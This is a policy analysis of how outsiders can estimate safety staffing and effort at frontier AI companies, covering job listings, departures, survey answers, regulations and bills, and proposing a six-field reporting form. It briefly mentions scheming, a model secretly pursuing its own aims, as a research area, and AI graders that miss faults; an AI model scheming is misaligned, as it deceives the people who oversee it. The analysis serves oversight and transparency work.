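Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of public job listings at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorised the jobs that several frontier developers were advertising in early March. Research made up 12 per cent of the open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share of sales and related jobs had risen from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI.

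Their analysis has no category for safety, but an outsider could use the archive to create one by setting a rule for which listings count and merging duplicates, such as the same job advertised in three cities. The outsider could then record when each safety listing appeared and disappeared, and compare the number of new safety listings each month with the number of new listings overall. The wording of listings could also show when a company started recruiting for work on a new problem.

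The choice of rule would greatly affect the result. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an automated survey of 3,156 job listings at 25 companies in May, counted 18 open roles in safety and alignment at Anthropic and 48 in trust and safety. It grouped both with 25 legal and compliance roles and described all 91 as necessary for selling to governments and large companies. The 91 roles were 21 per cent of Anthropic's open roles, which implies a total of about 430.

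| Roles counted | Open roles at Anthropic | Share of all its open roles |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 18 | 4% |
| Safety and alignment; trust and safety | 66 | 15% |
| Safety and alignment; trust and safety; legal and compliance | 91 | 21% |

Comparisons between companies also depend on whether one looks at the number of open safety roles or their share of all open roles. The same survey found six open safety and alignment roles at Google DeepMind, a third as many as at Anthropic. But Google DeepMind had only about 67 open roles in total, so safety's share was 9 per cent, roughly twice Anthropic's.

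*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter analysis from around the end of 2025, grouped jobs differently. Its safety category combined AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, while alignment and interpretability jobs counted as research. Its count of safety jobs would therefore include an opening for someone to protect a company's office network but not one for an alignment researcher.

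The newsletter's author used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to sort the 708 job listings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and questioned most of its findings. Anthropic had the most safety roles, and OpenAI's alignment team was not hiring publicly. The total may be incomplete. Denain and Hutcheson found that 21 chip-related jobs made up 3 per cent of OpenAI's listings, which implies that OpenAI alone had about 700 listings in early March. Either hiring grew very quickly over the winter or the newsletter missed many listings.

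Job vacancies are a poor guide to how many people already work on safety. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet, and one listing could lead to one hire, ten or none. Vacancies can also rise because a team is shrinking. If a 60-person team with no open roles loses 15 people and advertises for replacements, it has 15 vacancies but only 45 staff. When a listing disappears, the company may have filled the job or abandoned it.

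A lack of vacancies is just as hard to interpret. The newsletter's author took the absence of alignment listings at OpenAI as a sign that the company was giving less priority to AI safety, and linked it to two teams the company had dissolved in 2024. But the author acknowledged, about OpenAI's shortage of research listings in general, that the teams might be full or might recruit privately. OpenAI did have alignment staff at about this time, since it listed several groups working on alignment in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 survey.

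Job listings are better evidence about changes in a company's plans. If safety roles, defined the same way each year, fell from 10 per cent of a company's new listings to 3 per cent the next year, outsiders would have good reason to ask why. Epoch AI's archive makes this comparison possible for Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Following departures and dissolved teams

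Outsiders can often learn about resignations and reorganisations from the news. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which was meant to ensure that the company's work benefited humanity. Intelligibberish reports that the team had existed for 16 months and that OpenAI moved its seven employees to other parts of the company. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", a role studying how the world will change in response to AI.

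Closing the team could have reduced OpenAI's safety staff by at most seven, or 3.5 per cent of the reported 200, and by fewer if some members continued similar work elsewhere in the company. Dissolving a team is better evidence of a company's priorities than of how many people work on safety, because a team with its own leader and budget can pursue questions that its members might have to drop once they work for someone else.

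Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same month. In a departure letter that Intelligibberish quotes, Sharma wrote of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter is useful testimony about how it felt to do safety work at the company. Intelligibberish also treats the resignation as a sign that Anthropic was investing too little in safety, but one person's departure doesn't show how big the team was or whether Anthropic hired a replacement.

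Coverage of departures often mixes safety staff with everyone else. Tech Brew (2026) reported on a series of exits from AI companies in one month and suggested that they pointed to a bigger ethical problem, though it noted that turnover at large technology firms is normal. The people it named include Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two of xAI's founders, whose departures are not evidence that the company cut its safety team.

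Departures also get far more attention than arrivals. If a company loses ten safety researchers and hires fifteen, its team has grown, but the public will probably hear more about the ten. A run of resignations, especially by people who give similar explanations, is a reason to suspect that a company's safety work is getting weaker, but outsiders can't tell whether the team has shrunk without also knowing how many people joined.

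### Asking the companies

The simplest way to estimate safety staffing is to ask the companies. The Future of Life Institute has asked them about the size of their technical safety teams in three editions of its survey. Its examples of technical safety work include testing for dangerous capabilities, interpretability and finding ways to supervise very capable models.

This is the only one of the survey's nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams that concerns staff numbers. The others cover:

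- whether the company released the same version of the model that it had tested
- whether it must notify the authorities about an unacceptably dangerous model
- how much of its safety framework it has put into practice
- whether it has a plan for keeping highly capable AI under control
- how it would respond to an emergency
- whether it supports certain principles for keeping a model's reasoning readable
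- whether it has tested models after training them to be good at dangerous tasks, and in which areas (two questions)

The institute's definition could make the answers much easier to compare than outside estimates, but it leaves out policy staff and most content moderators.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3 in AI safety, 1 in product safety | No number | Did not return the survey |
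| Z.ai | Declined to answer | 20–30 | 10+ |
| OpenAI | No number | No number | No number |
| Anthropic | No number | No number | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No number | No number | No number |
| Meta | No number | No number | No number |

Only xAI and Z.ai have given numbers for their safety staff, and outsiders can't compare either company's figures from one survey to the next. In July 2025, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that this information was confidential. Five months later it answered "20~30" for three teams, which worked on evaluation, safety and post-training (the later stages of training a model). In 2026 it answered "10+" for a single Safety Center that works on immediate product safety.

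The number of people doing safety work at Z.ai may not have changed, even though its two answers look like a cut of half or more. The later answer leaves out the evaluation and post-training teams, and "10+" has no upper limit. The earlier answer may also have been too high, because post-training staff presumably spend much of their time making the model more useful.

xAI's answer of four in July 2025 is close to the two or three that Mentat cites. When the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there a year later, the team may have disappeared, or the institute may have thought that three or four people were too few to matter. Estimates for very small teams can agree well in absolute terms, since an error of two people makes little difference to the overall picture.

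Larger companies have described their safety work without giving its size. In 2026, OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including groups working on interpretability, dangerous capabilities and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. That could mean 40 people if each had five, or 200 if each had 25. OpenAI had listed seven the previous December, but the addition, Preparedness, was already part of the company, so the longer list isn't evidence of growth.

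Companies lose little by not disclosing how many safety staff they have. The 2026 index graded them on 37 indicators, which included whether they engaged with the survey but not the number of safety staff.

Companies may also distrust how the institute would use the number. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its reviewers include several people who share its concerns. A company with 30 safety researchers could reasonably expect the institute to say it needs more. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he took the growing number of responses as a sign that they care. Five of the nine companies responded in 2026, but evidently not all of them answered the staffing question.

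The institute's numbers also come from the companies themselves. A questionnaire can set a clear definition, but the institute can't see staff records to check whether a company followed it.

### The estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI has the most public evidence to compare. The percentages in the table are based on an assumed workforce of 4,500, the number reported in March 2026.

| Source and date | What it measures | Figure | Share of 4,500 staff |
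|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the whole field, September 2025 | Full-time technical safety researchers | 15 | 0.3% |
| The same estimate | Technical safety and governance staff | 25 | 0.6% |
| Reports that Mentat cites | Safety team | About 200 | 4.4% |
| Zico Kolter, OpenAI board member | People working on safety across several teams | About 200 | 4.4% |
| *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, May 2026 | Trust and safety vacancies | 58 | Not comparable |
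| Future of Life Institute survey, July 2026 | Technical safety staff | No number | – |

The highest estimate is 13 times the lowest, or eight times if the lowest includes governance staff. Growth probably explains little of the gap, because OpenAI would have had to expand a team of 15 more than tenfold within months. At the time, resignations and closures were getting more attention than any such expansion.

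The estimate of 15 is probably too low. OpenAI listed seven safety subteams and projects in December 2025, and 15 people would have meant only about two for each. Kolter's figure of 200 includes teams for model policy and investigations as well as technical research. Under the institute's definition, the number would probably fall between 15 and 200, which is a very wide range.

The two figures of 200 also confirm each other less than they appear to, because both may come from the same source inside OpenAI. Kolter's is the most credible public figure for OpenAI's safety staff, and it came from someone with access to the company.

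## What a common reporting standard would contain and who could require it

Outsiders would have less reason to guess at safety staffing if companies had to report it in a standard form. At the end of 2026, the rules for frontier developers require safety policies and test summaries. Some rules also require developers to devote enough time and resources to testing, but not to publish how much they devoted.

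### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has the most detailed terms on effort. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signing is one way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Developers who sign commit to giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying severe risks from its models and keeping them acceptably low.

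Appendix 3 of the code covers model evaluations. Signatories agree to use evaluation teams with relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or several years' experience in the field, and to give those teams enough access, information, time and resources. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most risks and most kinds of test. This is a benchmark rather than a strict minimum, so a developer could justify a shorter period for a simple test. The code gives no number for staff or compute, but signatories agree to provide adequate staffing and enough compute to run long tests, run several at once and repeat them.

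The code also commits senior management to giving the people who handle severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. Each company decides how much is enough, and the AI Office could ask a company how it decided.

Most of the resulting documents go to the AI Office, not the public. When a signatory releases a covered model, it gives the office a report on its risk assessment, its safeguards and any outside evaluations. It has to publish only summaries of the report and the framework, and only if the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The public might not learn whether a developer gave its evaluators the full 20 days or gave them five and justified the shorter period.

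### State laws and the promises they enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies more on publication. Its full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

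That phrase is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring an effort figure. A developer could satisfy it by listing evaluators and their access windows, or by stating in one sentence that two organisations tested the model. The law doesn't require developers to report safety staff, testing hours, compute or spending.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows the Californian law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't require figures on the effort they put into safety either.

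Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine may discourage precise promises. If a developer promised every outside evaluator 20 working days and allowed only 15, the violation would be clear, but a court would find a violation much harder to identify if the developer had promised "appropriate" time.

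In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for the safety frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on giving internal auditors a role.

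A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could triple the median score by copying one another. But the scores measure written promises, and only a record of the work would show whether a company does more or less testing than its framework says.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, also has a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. If evaluators also routinely published how long they had access, readers wouldn't have to rely on developers for that figure.

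### The White House deadlines

The nearest federal deadline comes from a voluntary agreement. On 3 December 2026, the White House published dated commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed an accord with the government in September. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

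The commitment to form a team is a promise about effort, but as Stan reports it, the team has no minimum size. The commitment could matter most at SpaceX, which owns xAI, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in July. SpaceX could meet the commitment with two people or with 200, and outsiders would need a published headcount to know which.

In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had already told the Senate that voluntary commitments were insufficient because they reach only as far as the companies allow. The signatories, which include the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, which has tested models for OpenAI, asked for mandatory, independent audits. They wanted the government to set the safety standards but didn't ask for staffing or spending figures.

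### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills: FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the original FRONTIER Act, and Trahan has since released a revised version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework covering nine topics. The topics include risk thresholds, the use of third parties, cybersecurity and incident response, but not safety staff, compute or budget. These developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks.

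The July text does use one measure of spending. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, and government-licensed organisations would then also assess it. Development spending is defined to include evaluation and security as well as training, so a developer near a threshold would have to work out what it spends on evaluation, but only as part of a total that decides whether the law covers it. Reporting evaluation as a separate line would take little extra work.

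An organisation applying for a licence would also have to give the government the technical qualifications of the people who would carry out its assessments. None of the nine topics in a developer's framework covers the qualifications of the developer's own testers.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Their November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency and civil penalties, but not figures on safety effort.

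A clause in the later draft, which Hashim and colleagues quote, comes closer. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on compute without seeing how much a company used. A company that recorded its compute use would already have the total it needed to calculate safety's share of research compute. However, most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

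Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would evaluate the model. A licensing authority can usually ask applicants for supporting evidence, so it could request figures on safety effort even if the law didn't list them.

### A one-page form

A common form could cover safety effort in six fields. The first four in the table describe how one model was tested, and the last two describe the company.

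| Field | Definition and unit | Denominator | Period | Public or confidential | How an auditor would check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester hours by expertise | Hours people spend attacking the model or judging its answers, split into subject experts, AI security specialists and others, and into employees and outsiders | Testers in each group | First test to release | Totals public; hours for each risk confidential | Match a sample of timesheets and invoices with test-account logs |
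| Access window | Working days from an outside evaluator's first working access until its findings are due, minus days without access | Working days from first access to release | Each evaluation | Public | Ask the evaluator and check access logs |
| Automated test runs | Completed runs of safety tests, and how many of them people checked | Distinct scenarios | First test to release | Public | Count runs in the logs and repeat a sample |
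| Evaluation compute | GPU-hours on a named chip, including the models that attack and grade | Compute used to train the model | First test to release | GPU-hours public; ratio confidential | Compare with data-centre job records |
| Safety FTEs | Staff time on safety research, safety testing and model safeguards, in full-time equivalents | All research and engineering FTEs | Average over a year | Total and share public after six months; team sizes confidential | Compare with payroll and interview a sample of staff |
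| Share of research compute | Extra compute for safety research and testing, as a percentage | All compute for research and training, excluding customers' use | Average over a year | Percentage public; amounts confidential | Examine a sample of computing jobs |

Whether information is public or confidential depends on what rivals and attackers could learn from it. For example, publishing the ratio of evaluation compute to training compute would let rivals calculate the size of the training run.

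The definition of safety full-time equivalents (FTEs) excludes content moderation and information security. Another reporting form could reasonably include them, but companies' totals would then depend heavily on how many customers they had. So that staff don't have to record every hour, managers could estimate each quarter how much of their team's time went to safety, leaving out anyone who spent less than a tenth of their time on it.

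"Extra compute" means compute the company would not have used without the safety work, so it excludes training the main model.

Each row should also have room for a sentence on anything that ran short, an idea borrowed from audit cards. A note such as "The evaluator dropped two tests because access began a week late" may be more useful to readers than the number of days.

The form also needs a line for the model's origin, because many developers build on models that someone else trained and tested. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "safety card" for models whose parameters anyone can download. The card would show which earlier models shaped the new one, how developers trained it to behave, and how they tested its safety. On an effort form, a developer could link to the earlier model's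 figures and report only the work it added, so that several companies don't each claim the same hours of testing.

Developers are unlikely to arrive at a common format on their own. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had a model card but only 376 had fields specifically about safety. The style of a card depended mostly on which company had written it, and models with more downloads did not have more thorough documentation, so public demand had apparently done little to standardise the cards.

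### The form for two OpenAI models

The next table fills in the form for ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra, using figures from OpenAI's accounts of them. "Blank" means OpenAI hasn't given the figure.

| Field | ChatGPT agent (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tester hours by expertise | FAR.AI, 40; virologists, 10–20; invited biology experts, 21–35; red teamers with biosafety doctorates, blank | The two-day workshop with 25 biology experts doesn't count, because it concerned future models |
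| Access window | FAR.AI, two weeks; UK AI Security Institute, blank | Apollo Research, 3 days |
| Automated test runs | At least 1,738 in cybersecurity | 10,000 on a simulated research task; more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks |
| Evaluation compute | Blank | 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated testing |
| Safety FTEs | Blank | Blank |
| Share of research compute | Blank | Blank |

The two company-wide fields stay blank for both models. Zico Kolter's estimate of about 200 people working on safety at OpenAI can't fill the FTE field because it is a headcount. If half of those people worked on safety full time and the other half one day a week, they would amount to 120 FTEs.

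Several of the filled cells don't meet the form's definitions. The 200,000 GPU-hours leave out compute used by the attacking models, which the form would include. The two weeks listed for FAR.AI are when it spent its 40 hours, and its access may have lasted longer. The run counts cover a few tests and don't show how many transcripts people read.

The table also shows hours of human testing for ChatGPT agent and GPU-hours for Astra. A reader couldn't tell from these figures alone whether OpenAI replaced human testers with automated ones or only changed what it published. If OpenAI reported the same fields for both models, the reader could compare them directly.

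OpenAI could probably fill in many of the blanks from existing records. It knows which outside red teamers it recruited, and its systems presumably log when they used the model. The number of full-time-equivalent safety staff would take more work to estimate.

### Ways to game the form

Suppose 20 experts spend a total of 400 hours testing a model. The developer could hire members of the public for another 8,600 hours, at an assumed $20 an hour, and report 9,000 hours for an extra $172,000. A breakdown of hours by expertise would show that experts did 4.4 per cent of the work. To stop the developer from calling everyone an expert, the form would need to set minimum qualifications for experts. It could adapt those in the EU code, and an auditor could check testers' CVs against them.

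A developer could also provide a long access window to an outdated or faulty version of the model. The form should therefore list both the total access period and the time the evaluator had after the developer last told it to repeat its tests. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, these would be two weeks and about two days, the time between OpenAI's warning of a possible bug and METR's preliminary report. Counting only the shorter period may be too harsh, since METR learned something useful from the earlier versions.

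Developers can easily inflate the number of automated runs by repeating the same scenario, so the form also includes the number of distinct scenarios. A developer could still change the wording slightly and count each version as a new scenario, so an auditor would need to read a sample. Developers can inflate evaluation compute just as easily by using a needlessly large model to grade answers. But if GPU-hours tripled while scenarios and runs stayed the same, readers could ask the developer why. There might be a good reason, such as longer tasks.

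A reporting standard should include a rule from financial accounting to deal with relabelled staff. When a listed company changes how it calculates a figure, it normally recalculates the previous year's figure in the same way. Suppose a developer has 60 safety FTEs in both years, but this year also counts its 90 content moderators as safety staff, which raises the total to 150. If it had 85 moderators last year, last year's recalculated total is 145, and the published increase is about 3 per cent instead of 150 per cent.

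Auditors can't examine every computing job, but they could draw a random sample in which a job's chance of selection is in proportion to the compute it used, much as financial auditors select transactions in proportion to their value. If 10 per cent of the compute labelled as safety went to mislabelled jobs, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). If only 1 per cent was mislabelled, auditors would need about 300 jobs for the same chance, though an error that small would hardly change the published share.

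Sampling works only if the auditor can recognise a mislabelled job. Two honest auditors could disagree about how to label a project that makes a model both more reliable and safer. The form could let companies report such projects as a separate "mixed" percentage. Readers could then distinguish a company with 5 per cent clearly for safety and 15 per cent mixed from one with 20 per cent clearly for safety.

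None of these checks stops a company from spending 1,000 expert hours on a risk that the model doesn't pose. Readers could spot that problem only from a description of the tests, so the form would need to accompany method reporting such as STREAM.

### Cost to small developers

Much of the work of reporting is the same whatever a company's size, so it takes a larger share of staff time at small companies. If filling in the form takes 30 working days a year and each employee works 225 days, it would use about 0.003 per cent of annual labour in a company of 4,000 people and about 0.33 per cent in a company of 40.

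An outside audit would cost much more than filling in the form. Brundage and colleagues estimated that their most basic level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, though their audits would cover far more than effort figures. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold would be spending about $333 million a year on AI development. An audit at $600,000 would be 0.18 per cent of that, compared with 12 per cent for a start-up spending $5 million a year.

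A common standard could use the FRONTIER Act's two size classes to determine which fields each developer completes. Large developers could complete the four fields about individual models, and very large ones all six. Smaller companies could use the form voluntarily, without an audit.

Exact figures can also be more sensitive for a small company. A developer with five safety researchers would report a fall of 20 per cent when one left, and rivals might work out who it was. It could instead report a range, such as "fewer than 10". For teams of 10 or more, the ranges should be narrow enough that losing half its team would move a company into a lower range.

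Many small developers would fall outside the rules. As Chae and colleagues point out, the EU and Californian requirements for frontier models apply mainly above thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. This spares small companies the cost, but it also lets someone take a thoroughly tested open model, remove its safeguards cheaply and publish no effort figures. A size threshold based on spending can't solve that problem, and the original developer's form would describe tests of a version people were no longer using.

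### When AI systems do the safety work

A form designed around human labour could penalise a developer for using AI to check more. Suppose a company's staff read all 10,000 transcripts from its safety tests one year. The next year, the company produces 200,000 transcripts, has an AI system read them all, and asks staff to check a random 2,000. Staff now read 80 per cent fewer transcripts, even though the total number reviewed is 20 times higher.

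The form would record 200,000 runs and the 2,000 that people checked. Staff can use the checked sample to estimate how often the AI reader is wrong. If it missed a fault in 0.5 per cent of transcripts, the sample would contain about ten of those mistakes. With no human checks, the company could report many reviews without knowing how reliable they were.

It is simpler to report people in FTEs and AI agents in compute than to count agents as staff. Compute that agents use for safety research would then raise the safety share of research compute without changing the number of safety staff. Some companies might want to count agents as staff, for example by adding 40 hours to the total when an agent does work that would take a person 40 hours. But that estimate would be hard to check, and a new model might do the same work twice as fast or make twice as many mistakes.

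Even this split could mislead, because if capability researchers use agents more heavily than safety researchers do, safety's share of staff could stay at 10 per cent while its share of the work fell. If the company published both company-wide fields, readers could detect this, because safety's share of research compute would fall relative to its share of staff. Training a large model could have the same effect, though, because it also raises the company's total compute.

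The form should name the model that did the testing or grading. When a developer's own model reviews a closely related one, both may miss the same problems, and more runs won't fix that. The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", and a regulator could not check such a requirement if companies reported human and AI work as one figure.

### Who could require it

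Several public bodies could ask for parts of the form, but their powers differ and some depend on bills that Congress hasn't passed.

| Body | Existing or proposed basis | Fields that fit best | Who would see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Code's terms on time, staff and compute for evaluations | Tester hours, access window, evaluation compute | The office, with summaries for the public |
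| California | Transparency reports on the involvement of outside evaluators | Access window | The public |
| US Commerce Department | FRONTIER Act, if passed | The four fields about individual models | The public, with redactions |
| CAISI | SAFE AI Act, if passed | Share of research compute; runs that people checked | Mainly the government |
| White House | Voluntary commitments | Safety FTEs | The companies' auditors, or the public if companies agreed |

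The AI Office could start soonest. Signatories have already promised their evaluators enough time and resources, so the office could ask for the figures to check that promise. The public would benefit only if the office encouraged companies to include the figures in their published summaries, or released industry averages.

California could make its phrase about outside evaluators more useful by recommending that developers list when each evaluator had access. Requiring staff or compute figures would probably take a new law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad, so even a recommended format could spread. Having one format before more states write their own would also help. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill on frontier models in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum,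 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

The FRONTIER Act could create a simpler route, because its July text would let a Commerce Department official set the formats for reports that developers have to publish or submit. If a later version kept this power, the department could design a standard table without asking Congress to approve each field. A developer might argue in court that a rule about format can't require it to disclose new kinds of information, so Congress would do better to specify the staff and compute figures in the law itself.

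There is also a case for waiting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, warns that comparable transparency reports and third-party audits depend on methods that don't yet exist. This objection is strongest for the share of research compute, since there is no agreed way to classify mixed projects, but it hardly applies to access windows, because a developer and an evaluator can count the days.

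A regulator could therefore require the four fields about individual models first and test the two company-wide fields in private. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December could run the trial. If two auditors independently filled in the FTE and compute fields for the same company and arrived at safety shares of 5 and 15 per cent, the regulator would know that the definitions weren't ready for publication.
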